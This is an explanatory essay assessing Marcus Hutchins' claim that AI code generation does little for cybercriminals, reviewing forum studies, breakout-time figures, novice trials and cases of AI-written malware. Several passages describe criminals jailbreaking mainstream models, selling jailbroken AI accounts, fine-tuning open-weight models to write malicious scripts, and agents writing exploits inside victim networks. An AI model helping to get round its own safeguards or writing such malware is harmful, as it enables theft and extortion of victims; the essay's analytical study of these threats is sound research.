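# Marcus Hutchins' argument that writing code is not what limits cybercriminals

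## What Hutchins argues, and what a bottleneck is

Marcus Hutchins is a British security researcher who in May 2017 stopped WannaCry, ransomware that was spreading by itself through computer networks around the world. Ransomware is a kind of malware (malicious software) that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money to unlock them. Since early 2023, Hutchins has argued that AI systems that write code add little to what cybercriminals can do, because criminals were never short of code. Many headlines at the time predicted instead that people with no technical skill would soon produce advanced malware by asking a chatbot for it.

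Hutchins' reasoning depends on the idea of a bottleneck, the stage of an operation that limits its total output. Improving any other stage does not increase that output. For example, a bakery limited by its one small oven does not sell more bread by buying a second mixer. Likewise, if writing code is not the bottleneck in cybercrime, better tools for writing it change little.

Hutchins has both written malware and worked to stop it. According to Schneier on Security's *On Marcus Hutchins* (2020), he wrote most of Kronos, a banking trojan (malware that steals online banking details). SC Magazine UK's *In Conversation with Marcus Hutchins* recounts that, only months after WannaCry, he was arrested in the United States on charges of helping to create and spread Kronos. He had stopped WannaCry by registering a web domain that appeared in its code, and he learned only later that the program encrypted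 files when it failed to reach that domain. He is now principal threat researcher at Expel, a company that detects and responds to intrusions for its customers.

Marcus Hutchins, who blogs as MalwareTech, wrote in *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026) that more than a decade as a threat intelligence analyst had let him study the source code and server configurations of some of the largest criminal operations in history. This experience is his main evidence for what criminals have and lack, and outsiders cannot check most of it. He also has a stake in advising companies against AI security products, since his employer competes for the same budgets, though the essay also criticizes firms that buy outsourced monitoring just to satisfy an insurer.

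### The stages of an attack for profit

An attacker who wants money needs code, infrastructure and distribution. The code is the malware and the scripts around it. The infrastructure is the servers, domains and accounts from which they run the attack and control the malware. Distribution is getting the malware, or a lure such as a fake invoice, in front of victims. Emotet, a network of hijacked computers, had infected 1.6 million systems by the time an international operation took it down in January 2021. It handled distribution by stealing its victims' mailboxes and replying in their names to emails they hadn't answered.

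Initial access is the first foothold in a victim's computer, account or network, and it may involve no malware. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a June 2026 case in which the intruder logged in with stolen credentials and only then ran an AI-written script to map the network. Other intruders exploit software flaws. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* cites Verizon's annual breach report, which ranks such flaws ahead of stolen credentials as the most common way in, at 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. A program that exploits a flaw is itself code, so initial access is not entirely separate from writing code.

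A ransomware crew then has to take over the network. One encrypted laptop is worth little, so the crew moves from machine to machine and gathers administrators' privileges until it can lock everything at once. Hutchins wrote in September 2026 that human operators still do most of this work. Throughout the attack, criminals also have to avoid detection by security software and defenders (evasion) and avoid being identified (operational security). The last step is monetisation, which means turning access or stolen data into money they can spend.

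WannaCry failed at that last stage. Hutchins estimates that it spread to between 3 and 16 million computers, more than any human crew could infect by hand. Ransomware usually creates a separate Bitcoin address for each victim, as Hutchins explained on the podcast Darknet Diaries. WannaCry did not, so its makers, probably North Korean, could not tell who had paid. The decryption did not work either, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations*, so victims who paid did not get their files back. But both faults lay in the code, which makes WannaCry weaker support for Hutchins' argument. Signs in that code also suggest that it escaped before its makers had finished it.

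### The argument in premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Anyone who wants working malicious code can already find it free or buy it.
2. Criminals prepare their malware before the attack, so writing it faster does not change what the victim faces.
3. Stages other than code limit what criminals achieve.
4. AI does little for those stages, and little for a novice, meaning a would-be attacker who cannot program and does not know how malware or networks work.

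Therefore AI code generation adds little to what criminals can do.

Hutchins developed his argument over three and a half years, starting with the claim about supply in MalwareTech's *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime* in February 2023. He wrote that ChatGPT could produce samples of malicious code because its makers had trained it on public code, and that a person who couldn't code could find thousands of finished examples through Google or hire a developer on an open hacking forum. By September 2026 he had extended the point to the whole market in criminal services, writing that attackers can rent nearly everything there for less than it costs to build and maintain with AI.

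Hutchins made the point about timing in an April 2026 interview, which Finch (2026) transcribed for Expel in *AI malware*. Intruders write their malware before they break in, he said, so "whether it took them three months or three hours" makes no real difference to the target. This holds for the first use of a piece of malware, but writing time matters again once defenders learn to recognise the malware and the criminals need a replacement. His 2023 essay partly answers this by arguing that criminals already pay "crypting services" to disguise malware from security software, and that those services do the job better than a chatbot.

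The premise that other stages limit criminals is the hardest to find in Hutchins' own words. In April 2026 he said that with malware "volume has never been the issue", since attackers had built networks of millions of hijacked machines long before generative AI. This rules out volume as the limit but doesn't identify another. The same month, Red Hot Cyber reported his view that attackers resort to phishing and other ways of tricking people more readily than to sophisticated technical attacks. In 2024 he told a London conference that cybercrime was still a human-oriented field. His Expel colleague Aaron Walton gave a fuller list in the April interview, saying that malware also needs delivery, control servers and people, and that these are "natural barriers" to entering the business. Expel's written summary of the conversation adds operational security. Hutchins does not set out the constraints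 as one list in that interview or in his essays of 2023, 2025 and 2026.

His September essay makes the premise even harder to pin down. He argues that the routes from a first foothold to a whole network vary little, that a simple script could probably follow them from start to finish, and that criminals haven't bothered to write one because they already succeed often enough. If he is right, skill at taking over networks is not especially scarce, and something else limits cybercrime, perhaps the number of criminals, how many victims pay, or the criminals' satisfaction with their current results. Hutchins does not say which, though he is confident that code is not the limit.

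His position on whether AI helps with the rest of the work has exceptions. In his 2023 essay, he dismissed AI phishing because Google Translate, a cheap freelance translator or a copied email already worked as well. But he allowed that troll farms and tech-support scams, which employ hundreds of people to talk to targets, might use a language model for some of the talking if it cost less than wages in developing countries. In April 2026, he also said it was easy to predict that automatic writing would lead to larger phishing campaigns. Both exceptions involve work limited by the cost of producing language, which a chatbot can plainly reduce.

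He was blunter about novices. In early 2023 he told CyberScoop's *Reality check* that he had been a malware developer for a decade and still needed three hours to get working code out of ChatGPT. He added that someone with no programming experience "won't even know what prompts to give it". He said much the same in April 2026 after further tests, although he also said that a report he published that month partly refuted his view.

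Hutchins' argument draws on a wider scepticism about AI. In MalwareTech's *Every Reason Why I Hate AI and You Should Too* (2025), which is not about cybercrime, he wrote that language models had peaked or soon would, and that an expert who prompts badly gets far better results than a layperson who prompts well. Two months earlier he had debated the podcaster Daniel Miessler, who summed up Hutchins' view of AI as "basically autocomplete" in the notes to Unsupervised Learning's *An AI Debate with Marcus Hutchins* (2025). The forecast of a peak was wrong, as models kept improving through 2026, but most of the bottleneck argument does not depend on it. If code is already for sale and criminals are held back by something else, a machine that wrote flawless malware would still change little. The claim about novices, however, does depend on the models being poor.

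### A crew and a newcomer

Some invented figures illustrate the reasoning. Suppose a ransomware crew can produce 40 malware builds a month, gain entry to 10 organisations, take over 4 networks and collect 2 ransoms. Each figure is the number of attacks that stage could handle if the others kept it supplied. Every ransom has to pass through all four stages, so the number of ransoms the crew collects each month is the smallest of the four figures, or min(40, 10, 4, 2) = 2.

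| Change | Builds | Entries | Takeovers | Collection capacity | Ransoms collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times the code | 400 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Twice the collection | 40 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Four times the collection | 40 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Producing ten times as much code earns the crew nothing extra. Doubling its capacity to collect doubles its income, but doubling it again adds nothing, because takeovers have become the bottleneck. AI that raised the middle columns could increase its income. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports an attack in which one hacker used AI agents (models that run tools and take many steps with little human direction) for most of the work, including negotiating with the victim.

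The table depends on two assumptions. The first is that each person works on only one stage. But a programmer who finishes a month's work in a day can spend the rest of the month chasing payments. If that raises the number of ransoms collected from 2 to 3, the crew gains a third ransom from AI code generation, even though the AI directly speeds up only the coding.

The other assumption is that the figures are capacities, but they could instead reflect failures. If the crew enters 10 networks, its attack succeeds in 4 of every 10, and half of those victims pay, it collects 10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2 ransoms. More builds would still add nothing, but malware that defenders catch less often, so that 6 attacks in 10 succeed, would bring in 3 ransoms. The argument is therefore much stronger against the idea that AI helps criminals by writing code faster than against the idea that it helps them by writing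 better code. To answer the second idea, Hutchins needs his further claim that AI tends to reproduce the most common techniques, which security software detects most easily.

Suppose a newcomer could get into 3 networks a month, take over 1 and collect 1 ransom, but has no malware. His output is min(0, 3, 1, 1) = 0, so code is his bottleneck. If an AI gives him 5 working builds, his output rises to 1 ransom a month.

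That counts as uplift only if the AI let him achieve more than he could have with the tools, services and searches he already had. If he could have bought the same malware, he would have collected the same ransom, and the AI saved him only the price. If he cannot get into any network, he collects nothing with or without the AI. So the code helps him collect a ransom only if he can carry out every other stage and had no other way to get the malware. Hutchins doubts that many such people exist. In his 2023 essay, he mocks the idea as "Schrodinger's hacker", an expert in malware design who cannot program and is too dense to use a search engine.

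Even a small uplift per person could matter in total. If a thousand newcomers each went from no ransoms a month to one, victims would pay a thousand more ransoms a month, even though no established crew had gained anything. What limits the trade as a whole is a separate question from what limits one newcomer. Hutchins' remarks on volume and preparation time bear on the first question, and his remarks on prompts and broken code bear on the second. Expel's own article on the April interview, Scholes (2026), in *AI malware*, sums up the change as "a lower floor, not a higher ceiling". The phrase is Expel's, not Hutchins', and implies a larger gain for newcomers than he conceded.

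Drew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, raised the concern about newcomers to cybercrime in the same CyberScoop article in which Hutchins dismissed it. Lohn agreed that free and ready-made attack tools were everywhere, and he worried for that reason. He said a chatbot could "guide hackers through the process of an intrusion", perhaps with no new malware involved. Lohn's newcomer lacks the knowledge to use existing code, and an AI could supply that knowledge without writing any code.

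## Do criminals already have the code they need?

In the 1980s and early 1990s, hackers mostly built their own tools. According to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), programmers then began selling tools that buyers found hard to use, later sold help with setting them up, and eventually ran the tools themselves and charged for access. This led to crime-as-a-service, an underground market in which criminals sell or rent malware, network access, phishing kits and other parts of an attack. A customer with little technical skill can buy access to hacked computers from one group and rent a network of hijacked machines from another.

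In September 2026 MalwareTech listed some of the services criminals can rent: malware, tools that disguise it, spam, phishing, programmers, and access to company networks. Hutchins argues that these services are cheaper than anything a criminal could build with AI. He says they are also better, because a language model's output drifts towards the average of its training data while specialists keep improving their product. He gives no prices to support the comparison, though he has been a seller himself. Criminals who read his blog paid for his sample code, and he told SecurityWeek that once he had sold a piece of code he didn't see it again.

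Hughes and colleagues found that much the same market still operates. Forum users mostly rely on ready-made scripts for crime-specific tasks, and the scripts' developers sell them at first, then give them away once they become less effective. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes a similar habit among criminals who use AI. Few try to build their own hacking models, since adapting existing ones is cheaper and more reliable.

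Criminals already had the code, but AI may still make it cheaper. By mid-2026, forum users were complaining that prices for software services were dropping and freelance work was getting scarce. A crew that pays less for malware keeps more of each ransom, and a few attacks that used to be too expensive become worth trying. But malware is only one of an established crew's costs.

### When writing time matters

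SQL Slammer, a self-spreading program released in 2003, supports Hutchins' remark that volume was never the problem. It doubled the number of machines it had infected every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable one in under ten minutes. Criminals didn't lack variety either. In the April 2026 interview that Finch transcribed, Hutchins pointed out that long before generative AI, criminals could buy malware that rewrites its own code. Security companies responded by watching what a program does instead of what its code looks like.

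His claim that preparation time makes no difference to the victim is weaker, because some code is useful only briefly. When a software maker announces a flaw, attackers race to write a program that exploits it before customers install the fix. An exploit written in three hours can be used against many systems that would have been fixed if it had taken three months. Sophos (2026) found in a report on AI and security that the time attackers need to exploit a flaw is shrinking faster than the time defenders need to patch it. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA cut the deadline for fixing the most dangerous flaws to three days.

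At least one intruder has also used AI to write code after breaking in. Compare the Cloud's *Sophos finds AI compressing cyberattack timelines from weeks to days* (2026) describes an attacker who ran 12 AI agents inside a victim's network, where they wrote and tested 80 exploit modules and 70 ways of avoiding detection within days. Sophos thinks AI brought speed but nothing new in kind. If Hutchins' premise is right, though, that speed shouldn't matter. His premise holds for finished malware that a crew brings along, but not for code that someone has to write to exploit a newly announced flaw or get past a particular network's defences.

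### What is scarce when everything is for sale

Hughes and colleagues agree with Hutchins that coding "was not a rate limiting step" for criminal businesses. They put more weight on dull work such as administration, dealing with customers and cashing out, which police and hosting companies try to make harder. This part of their account relies mainly on earlier research, some of which also describes saturation, where criminals compete for the same victims, servers or hijacked machines until there is little left to gain.

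The best-known evidence for a payment bottleneck is *Click Trajectories* (2011), by Kirill Levchenko and colleagues. They followed the links in spam, bought some of the advertised pills, fake watches and software, and traced where the money went. A handful of banks processed the payments for 95% of the goods. Spammers could replace a web address or a server cheaply, but few banks would take their business.

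Ransomware crews escaped that constraint by demanding cryptocurrency, but they still need victims to pay. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024, and attributed the drop to police action and victims' growing refusal to pay. Better code would do little to counter either cause.

Initial access is a harder case because criminals can buy it too. If being able to buy code means that code isn't a bottleneck, the same reasoning would seem to rule out access, spam, hosting and hired operators as bottlenecks, leaving nothing to limit cybercrime.

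Access to a company's network, unlike code, mostly can't be copied. A seller can supply one malware program to a thousand crews, at least until security software detects it. A foothold in a particular company is worth much less once another crew has encrypted the network. Suppose, with invented figures, that brokers produce 500 usable footholds a month and 100 crews could each handle ten. Any one crew can get its ten by paying more, so for that crew access is only an expense. Together, the crews still can't attack more than 500 companies a month through those brokers. If AI gave another 100 crews all the malware they wanted, they would bid up the price of footholds and the number of attacks would stay the same.

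Real footholds may not be that scarce. Hutchins doesn't think criminals struggle to get into networks, and said in April that they were doing so very easily before AI. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who names stolen passwords and unpatched devices at the edge of a network as the usual routes. Both are plentiful. The evidence for a bottleneck is therefore stronger for payment than for access, though the payment evidence comes from spam and ransomware, which are only part of cybercrime.

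### What criminals do with AI

In May 2026 the University of Edinburgh announced the study by Hughes and colleagues at Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde. They searched CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (getting an AI to write a program from plain-language requests). They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025.

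Two researchers then read 3,203 of these closely. They drew 600 at random, half of them spread across topics that software had identified. A language model picked the other 2,603 as being about AI coding. The authors warn that the model's selection alone gives a "wholly misleading" picture, because coding was a small part of what forum users did with AI.

Criminals had the most success using AI in schemes that already depended on volume. They filled websites with generated articles to earn advertising money, ran social media bots, and kept up conversations in romance scams. Skilled programmers used chatbots for ordinary coding, much as they had used search engines before, while novices reported little benefit. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability or to make remote-control malware harder to detect. They also found no one selling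 AI services for running botnets or cashing out, although AI would help most with those tasks, judging by their own account of the bottlenecks.

The researchers later added discussions up to July 2026 and read another 575 threads. From January, large numbers of forum users took up Claude for coding, though still mainly for generic software. Many announced that they had finished a project with AI and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. This is what one would expect if Hutchins is right, though much of this software was probably not malware.

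Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) studied more than 160 forum conversations over seven months. According to Hughes and colleagues, the three researchers also found criminals trying to get round the restrictions on mainstream models, and very little successful use of models built for crime.

Anyone can join the forums in CrimeBB, so the study provides little evidence about closed groups, including the more professional ransomware crews. People who have found something profitable may also keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues answer that real gains would have produced a secondary market by now, with sellers offering tools and guides.

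In June, *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reported on Sophos' *AI in the underground*, which found more criminals advertising for AI specialists since the start of the year. Others were selling access to Claude and ChatGPT, voice bots for phone fraud, and "AI-enabled" malware. One seller announced a marketplace for stolen company data that would use machine learning to pick out the valuable files, which would help criminals monetise what they steal. Sophos hadn't tested any of these products, and it noted that sellers use AI as a selling point. It also found many criminals who doubted AI's usefulness, and malware writers who feared for their income.

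Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reported a steeper rise, measured by Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection. Posts mentioning AI tools on the forums, markets and Telegram channels Halcyon monitored rose from 38 in December to 1,486 in February. Most of the offers were for stolen or jailbroken accounts with ordinary AI services, starting at ten cents. Some were probably scams, since Hughes and colleagues noticed a rise in fake resellers of Claude over the same months. The advertisements show that people hope to sell these products, but they don't show that criminals are using the products to attack people.

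Records of real intrusions show less use of AI than the advertisements suggest. Sophos reviewed 86 cases from the year to June 2026 that its staff had tagged as involving AI. The tag was correct in only 34, and in nearly all of those the attackers had used fake copies of AI software as bait. In *The 2026 Sophos Active Adversary Report is out*, the company's research team (sophosxops, 2026) saw "no AI-driven sea change" in more than 600 cases. Yet in July Sophos announced that criminals were actively incorporating AI into their work.

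The statements are easier to reconcile than they look. Incident responders see what happened on the victim's network, but they usually can't tell whether the attacker used AI to write a program or an email. Sophos reported in July that AI fraud had become operational, and that AI's contribution was to add scale and better language to old tricks.

### The withdrawn paper and PromptLock

Some of the evidence for widespread criminal use of AI was bad. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) reported that groups using AI had carried out 80.83% of 2,811 ransomware attacks. Two of the four authors worked at MIT's business school and two at Safe Security, a security company. The paper also listed WannaCry, from 2017, as an AI-powered attack.

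The 80.83% comes from 2,272 attacks, exactly the total the paper lists for eight groups. The paper labelled each group as AI-using and then counted all of its attacks, without evidence about whether the individual attacks involved AI. The labels were also weakly supported. For Akira, which accounted for 314 attacks in 2023 and 2024, the paper cites an article warning that the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025".

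MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after Beaumont, Hutchins and others criticized it, as TechRadar reported in *Well, that is awkward*. Hutchins later called the paper "outright fraud". Its method is bad enough to make the headline figure worthless, but that doesn't prove an intent to deceive.

The mistake over PromptLock was more innocent. In August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware. It was a prototype from New York University that didn't work outside the laboratory. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the researchers had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a site for checking suspicious files, without marking it as academic work. ESET corrected its report in early September but maintained that PromptLock was the first known ransomware of its kind.

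Hutchins uses PromptLock to show how eager the industry is to find AI attacks, and he is right that no criminal had deployed it. But NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains that the NYU team built it to show that a language model could carry out a whole attack for a user who can't code. PromptLock is some evidence of what criminals might do later, though it is no evidence of what they were doing in 2025.

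### The dispute over breakout time

Figures on speed pose a more serious challenge. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges. CrowdStrike (2026), a large security company, reported that the average breakout time for criminal intrusions fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. It also reported that "AI-enabled adversaries" had increased their activity by 89%, and presented AI as a cause of the faster breakouts.

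Hutchins accepts that attackers are getting faster but sees little evidence that AI is responsible. He writes that breakout times were already falling steadily before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. The averages in CrowdStrike's annual reports allow a rough check of that claim.

| Year | Average breakout time (minutes) | Fall in minutes | Fall in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 | – | – |
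| 2022 | 84 | 14 | 14 |
| 2023 | 62 | 22 | 26 |
| 2024 | 48 | 14 | 23 |
| 2025 | 29 | 19 | 40 |

The decline is fairly steady in minutes, as Hutchins says, but in percentage terms it was sharpest in 2025, when AI tools were much better. Only one of the four falls, from 2021 to 2022, came before ChatGPT, and one year's change is weak evidence of a long-standing trend.

flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a blog post that agrees with Hutchins' advice to defenders, objects to his dates as well. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, opened to a public preview in June 2021, and OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 that November. So even 2022 was not free of generative AI. Still, those early tools mostly completed lines of code or wrote text, and it is hard to see how they would have made an intruder much quicker at moving through a network.

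The blog also criticises Hutchins for calling the breakout times "solid numbers" while dismissing the 89%, although both come from the same CrowdStrike press release. He has a better defence than the blog allows. Breakout time is the interval between two events that CrowdStrike can observe, whereas the 89% depends on which attackers the company classes as AI-enabled and, as worded, covers everything those attackers do, with or without AI. The withdrawn paper reached its 80% in an uncomfortably similar way. CrowdStrike does give a few specific cases, including a criminal group it calls Punk Spider, which used AI-generated scripts to steal passwords faster and erase its traces. These cases show that AI has sped up some intrusions, but not that it changed the average.

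The blog is right, though, that outsiders can't inspect CrowdStrike's customer data or what Hutchins has seen inside criminal operations. Other academics can obtain CrimeBB under licence and check Hughes and colleagues' analysis, but its forum posts don't record how quickly anyone moved through a network.

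## Can AI turn a novice into a malware author?

For his February 2023 essay, Hutchins asked ChatGPT to write a program that would steal cookies from Chrome. Cookies are small files that, among other things, keep people logged in to websites, so a thief can use them to get into a victim's accounts. ChatGPT's program looked plausible but couldn't have worked. It searched for the cookies in a folder where his computer didn't keep them, expected the wrong file format, couldn't decrypt the cookies, and displayed the results on the victim's machine instead of sending them to the attacker. He explained on MalwareTech that he noticed all this because he could read code and knew how browsers and malware work; a beginner would have known only that the program failed.

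Hutchins also doubted that a novice could build malware with ChatGPT because it produced a different program each time he asked and lost track when he tried to combine several components. He expected better models to come with stricter filters, which would stop beginners from using them to make malware.

Hutchins' point about broken code no longer holds. By late 2026, AI models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A beginner doesn't need to understand an error if the model can run the program, find the fault and fix it.

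The filters have held up better. Hughes and colleagues found that after late 2024 forum users had growing trouble getting round the restrictions on mainstream models, and that methods that worked usually stopped working within a week. But nobody can enforce such restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run themselves. Forum users complained that these models were slower and much less capable than mainstream ones. In *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026) nevertheless trained some to write malicious scripts for Windows, using models small enough to run on consumer hardware. A novice probably couldn't do that training, but someone skilled could do it once and share the trained model.

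### Hutchins' tests in three roles

In the April 2026 interview that Finch transcribed, Hutchins described further tests. When he pretended to know nothing about coding or malware, he mostly got malware that didn't work. When he pretended to know a little about both, he got malware that used very common techniques, which antivirus software would probably stop. When he used his full expertise, he could hand the dull parts of the job to the AI and finish a little sooner. The AI never came up with a technique he didn't know.

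These results are hard to assess because Hutchins didn't say which models he used or when, how many attempts he made, or which security products he tried the malware against, and he showed no samples. An expert may also be a poor stand-in for a beginner, since he may unintentionally put some of his knowledge into his prompts, or give up when a beginner with time to spare would keep asking.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported at least one case that suggests otherwise. According to CircleID's *Advanced AI Is Reshaping the Cybercriminal Landscape at Alarming Speed*, AI-generated ransomware was sold as a service under the label "no-code malware". The sale doesn't prove that the ransomware worked well or that customers used it, but a product to sell is more than Hutchins got when he played a beginner.

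### Studies with real beginners

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. For *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) recruited 157 people and gave half of them access to leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

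Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with a technical background. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish whether AI helped.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. The researchers think it gave them some basic skills, or simply the motivation to carry on. This is close to Lohn's fear that a chatbot would give newcomers knowledge as well as code. Restrictions also hindered participants. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts.

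The trial measured hacking, not malware writing, so it tests Hutchins' claim only indirectly. Its results were also soon outdated. A few months later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents could solve each of the same challenges in under an hour, with prompts that needed no expertise.

A hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box produced less encouraging results for beginners. The event lasted 72 hours and had 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports a comparison of 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without. According to Mitchell's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams did worse. But teams weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so differences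 between the people may explain part of this.

A beginner who gets a working program may still struggle to maintain it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared coding agents with chatbots among 59 computer science students. The agents made students more productive and hid differences in their skill, but students who had used them understood their code less well and found it harder to extend. These students had more than five years of coding experience on average, so a novice would probably understand even less. This matters more for malware than for most software, because malware writers have to change their code whenever defenders learn to recognise it.

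Complaints on criminal forums fit this pattern. After large numbers of users started using Claude in early 2026, Hughes and colleagues found many newcomers complaining that they still needed substantial expertise to get anything useful from it. Complaints about AI projects that had become hard to maintain also grew much more common. Beginners who succeeded may not have posted about it.

### The argument from common techniques

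Hutchins' middle result, malware that works but gets caught, follows from a theory that language models tend to produce what is most common in the text they learn from. The malware techniques that appear most often in public text are also the ones security companies know best. So a model's malware should be easy to detect, unless a skilled developer tells it which techniques to avoid.

An early experiment gives Hutchins' argument mixed support. *MalGEN* (2025), a paper on testing malware defences, reports that Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 400 pieces of malware, of which only 211 compiled into programs that ran. That fits Hutchins' account of broken code. Yet about 38% of the samples got past antivirus software, a lot for code that should have been easy to catch. Getting past antivirus doesn't prove that a program would have done any damage, and the model is now very old.

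The theory also fits a model's first answer better than its later ones, because an attacker can test malware against a security product, report the failure to the model and ask for another version. The intruder in Sophos' case, who had 12 AI agents, did something like this. After enough rounds, the code depends on what the product missed as well as on what was common in the training data.

Real cases may make AI malware look cruder than it is. In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), Lindsay Kaye, head of threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, says the usual signs of AI authorship are tidy comments on every function, uniform messages and emojis. Compiling the source code removes the comments, and deliberate obfuscation hides still more. In her current job, Kaye had not knowingly taken apart any malware written entirely by AI. The samples that analysts can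 confidently attribute to AI are therefore likely to be those whose creators didn't bother to remove these signs.

In early 2026, IBM's security researchers found one of these samples, which they named Slopoly, in a ransomware attack. They called it unspectacular, but it kept the attackers' access to a server open for more than a week, according to The Hacker News (2026). IT Brew's *AI-generated malware off to a sloppy start for ransomware actors* (2026) reports that an IBM researcher expected the quality of such malware to improve. The attackers were an established crew with plenty of other malware, and they used Slopoly only after breaking in, so the case provides little evidence about novices.

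### Malware that rewrites itself

Many headlines have warned of AI malware that constantly rewrites its own code. Hutchins considers this an old trick that behavioural detection already counters. A program can get the number 2 by adding 1 and 1 or by subtracting 1 from 3, and enough substitutions like these make every copy look different. But each copy still opens the same files and interferes with the same programs, and security software can watch for that behaviour.

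Pianese and colleagues ran AI-written scripts and the real malware used as a reference in an isolated test system, then compared the suspicious events each one caused. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of kinds of event two programs share divided by the number that either one causes. If each causes 10 kinds of event and they share 9, the index is 9/11, or about 82%. The median for the AI scripts was 84.5%, and almost half matched their reference completely, even though the text of the code often differed a lot.

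This supports Hutchins on detection, but the researchers gave the models step-by-step descriptions of what each piece of malware did, so similar behaviour was the goal. Security analysts had prepared those descriptions with an AI's help, and a novice couldn't have written them. The experiment shows that malware's code can change without changing its behaviour, but it didn't test what a beginner would get from a vague request.

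The June 2026 intrusion in which the attacker ran an AI-written script to map a network illustrates the same point. Because the script was a one-off, antivirus software that looks for known code could not detect it, and SC Media reports that defenders needed to look for the malicious actions themselves. The script's title included the phrases "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that earlier versions did not fully work.

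A newer kind of malware contacts a language model while running. In November 2025, Google said it had found at least five malware families that use AI to alter themselves and hide (Geller, 2025, *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive*). Such malware could vary its actions as well as its code, which Hutchins' answer doesn't fully cover. His colleague Walton replies that any malware is limited by what it has to do. Malware that steals passwords, for example, must access them somehow, however its code is written. But behavioural detection works only if those actions look unusual on the victim's computer, and Hutchins soon reported a case in which they didn't.

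### HexagonalRodent

Later in April, Hutchins (2026) described a group he called HexagonalRodent in *Inside Lazarus*. Expel is highly confident that North Korea sponsors the group, which steals cryptocurrency from blockchain developers. Its members pose as recruiters, offer well-paid jobs and ask applicants to complete a coding test. The test contains hidden malware that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

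Expel began investigating after an infection at one of its customers in October 2025. Hutchins found the web pages the operators used to control infected computers, and another that seemed to track staff performance. A configuration mistake later exposed the tracker's database. It listed six teams and 31 campaign identifiers, and each identifier may stand for one operator. Hutchins calculated from the data that the group had taken 26,584 wallets from 2,726 infected systems.

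The wallets added to the database in the first three months of 2026 held up to $12 million, but that is not how much the group stole. Anyone who knows a wallet's public address can look up its balance, but spending the money requires a private key, and the database contained none. Many of the wallets also had hardware protection, which would probably have stopped the thieves from emptying them even with access to the owner's computer.

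Hutchins found it practically impossible to work out the real losses, because the wallets held thousands of different tokens and the thieves mostly moved them to new addresses. He traced money from at least 13 wallets to an address that North Korea was known to operate. That address had received more than $1.1 million in all, but he couldn't tell whether it was used only for this campaign.

The group used AI throughout its work. The operators accidentally leaked some prompts for two new tools, which confirmed that AI had written both. An older loader, a small program that starts the main malware, had the wordy comments and emojis typical of AI code. The group also used AI to build websites for fake companies and make portraits of the fake executives. Some applicants had used AI to check the coding tests and had exposed several of the fake recruiters. The operators responded by asking AI models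 to inspect the tests for malware before sending them out.

### The self-refutation

Hutchins wrote that the case at least partly refuted his theory that generative AI was unlikely to make malware development much easier. He told WIRED that the operators lacked the skill to write code or set up infrastructure. If so, AI helped them do both. Earlier that month, Walton had named control servers, part of that infrastructure, among the "natural barriers" to cybercrime.

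Hutchins thinks his prediction failed mainly because HexagonalRodent attacked individuals. He had been thinking of company networks, many of which use endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software that monitors what programs do on a computer. Individuals rarely have it. He adds that most personal computers run no anti-malware software, which overlooks the antivirus program that comes with Windows. His main point still holds, because malware doesn't need to be good at evading detection on computers with little monitoring.

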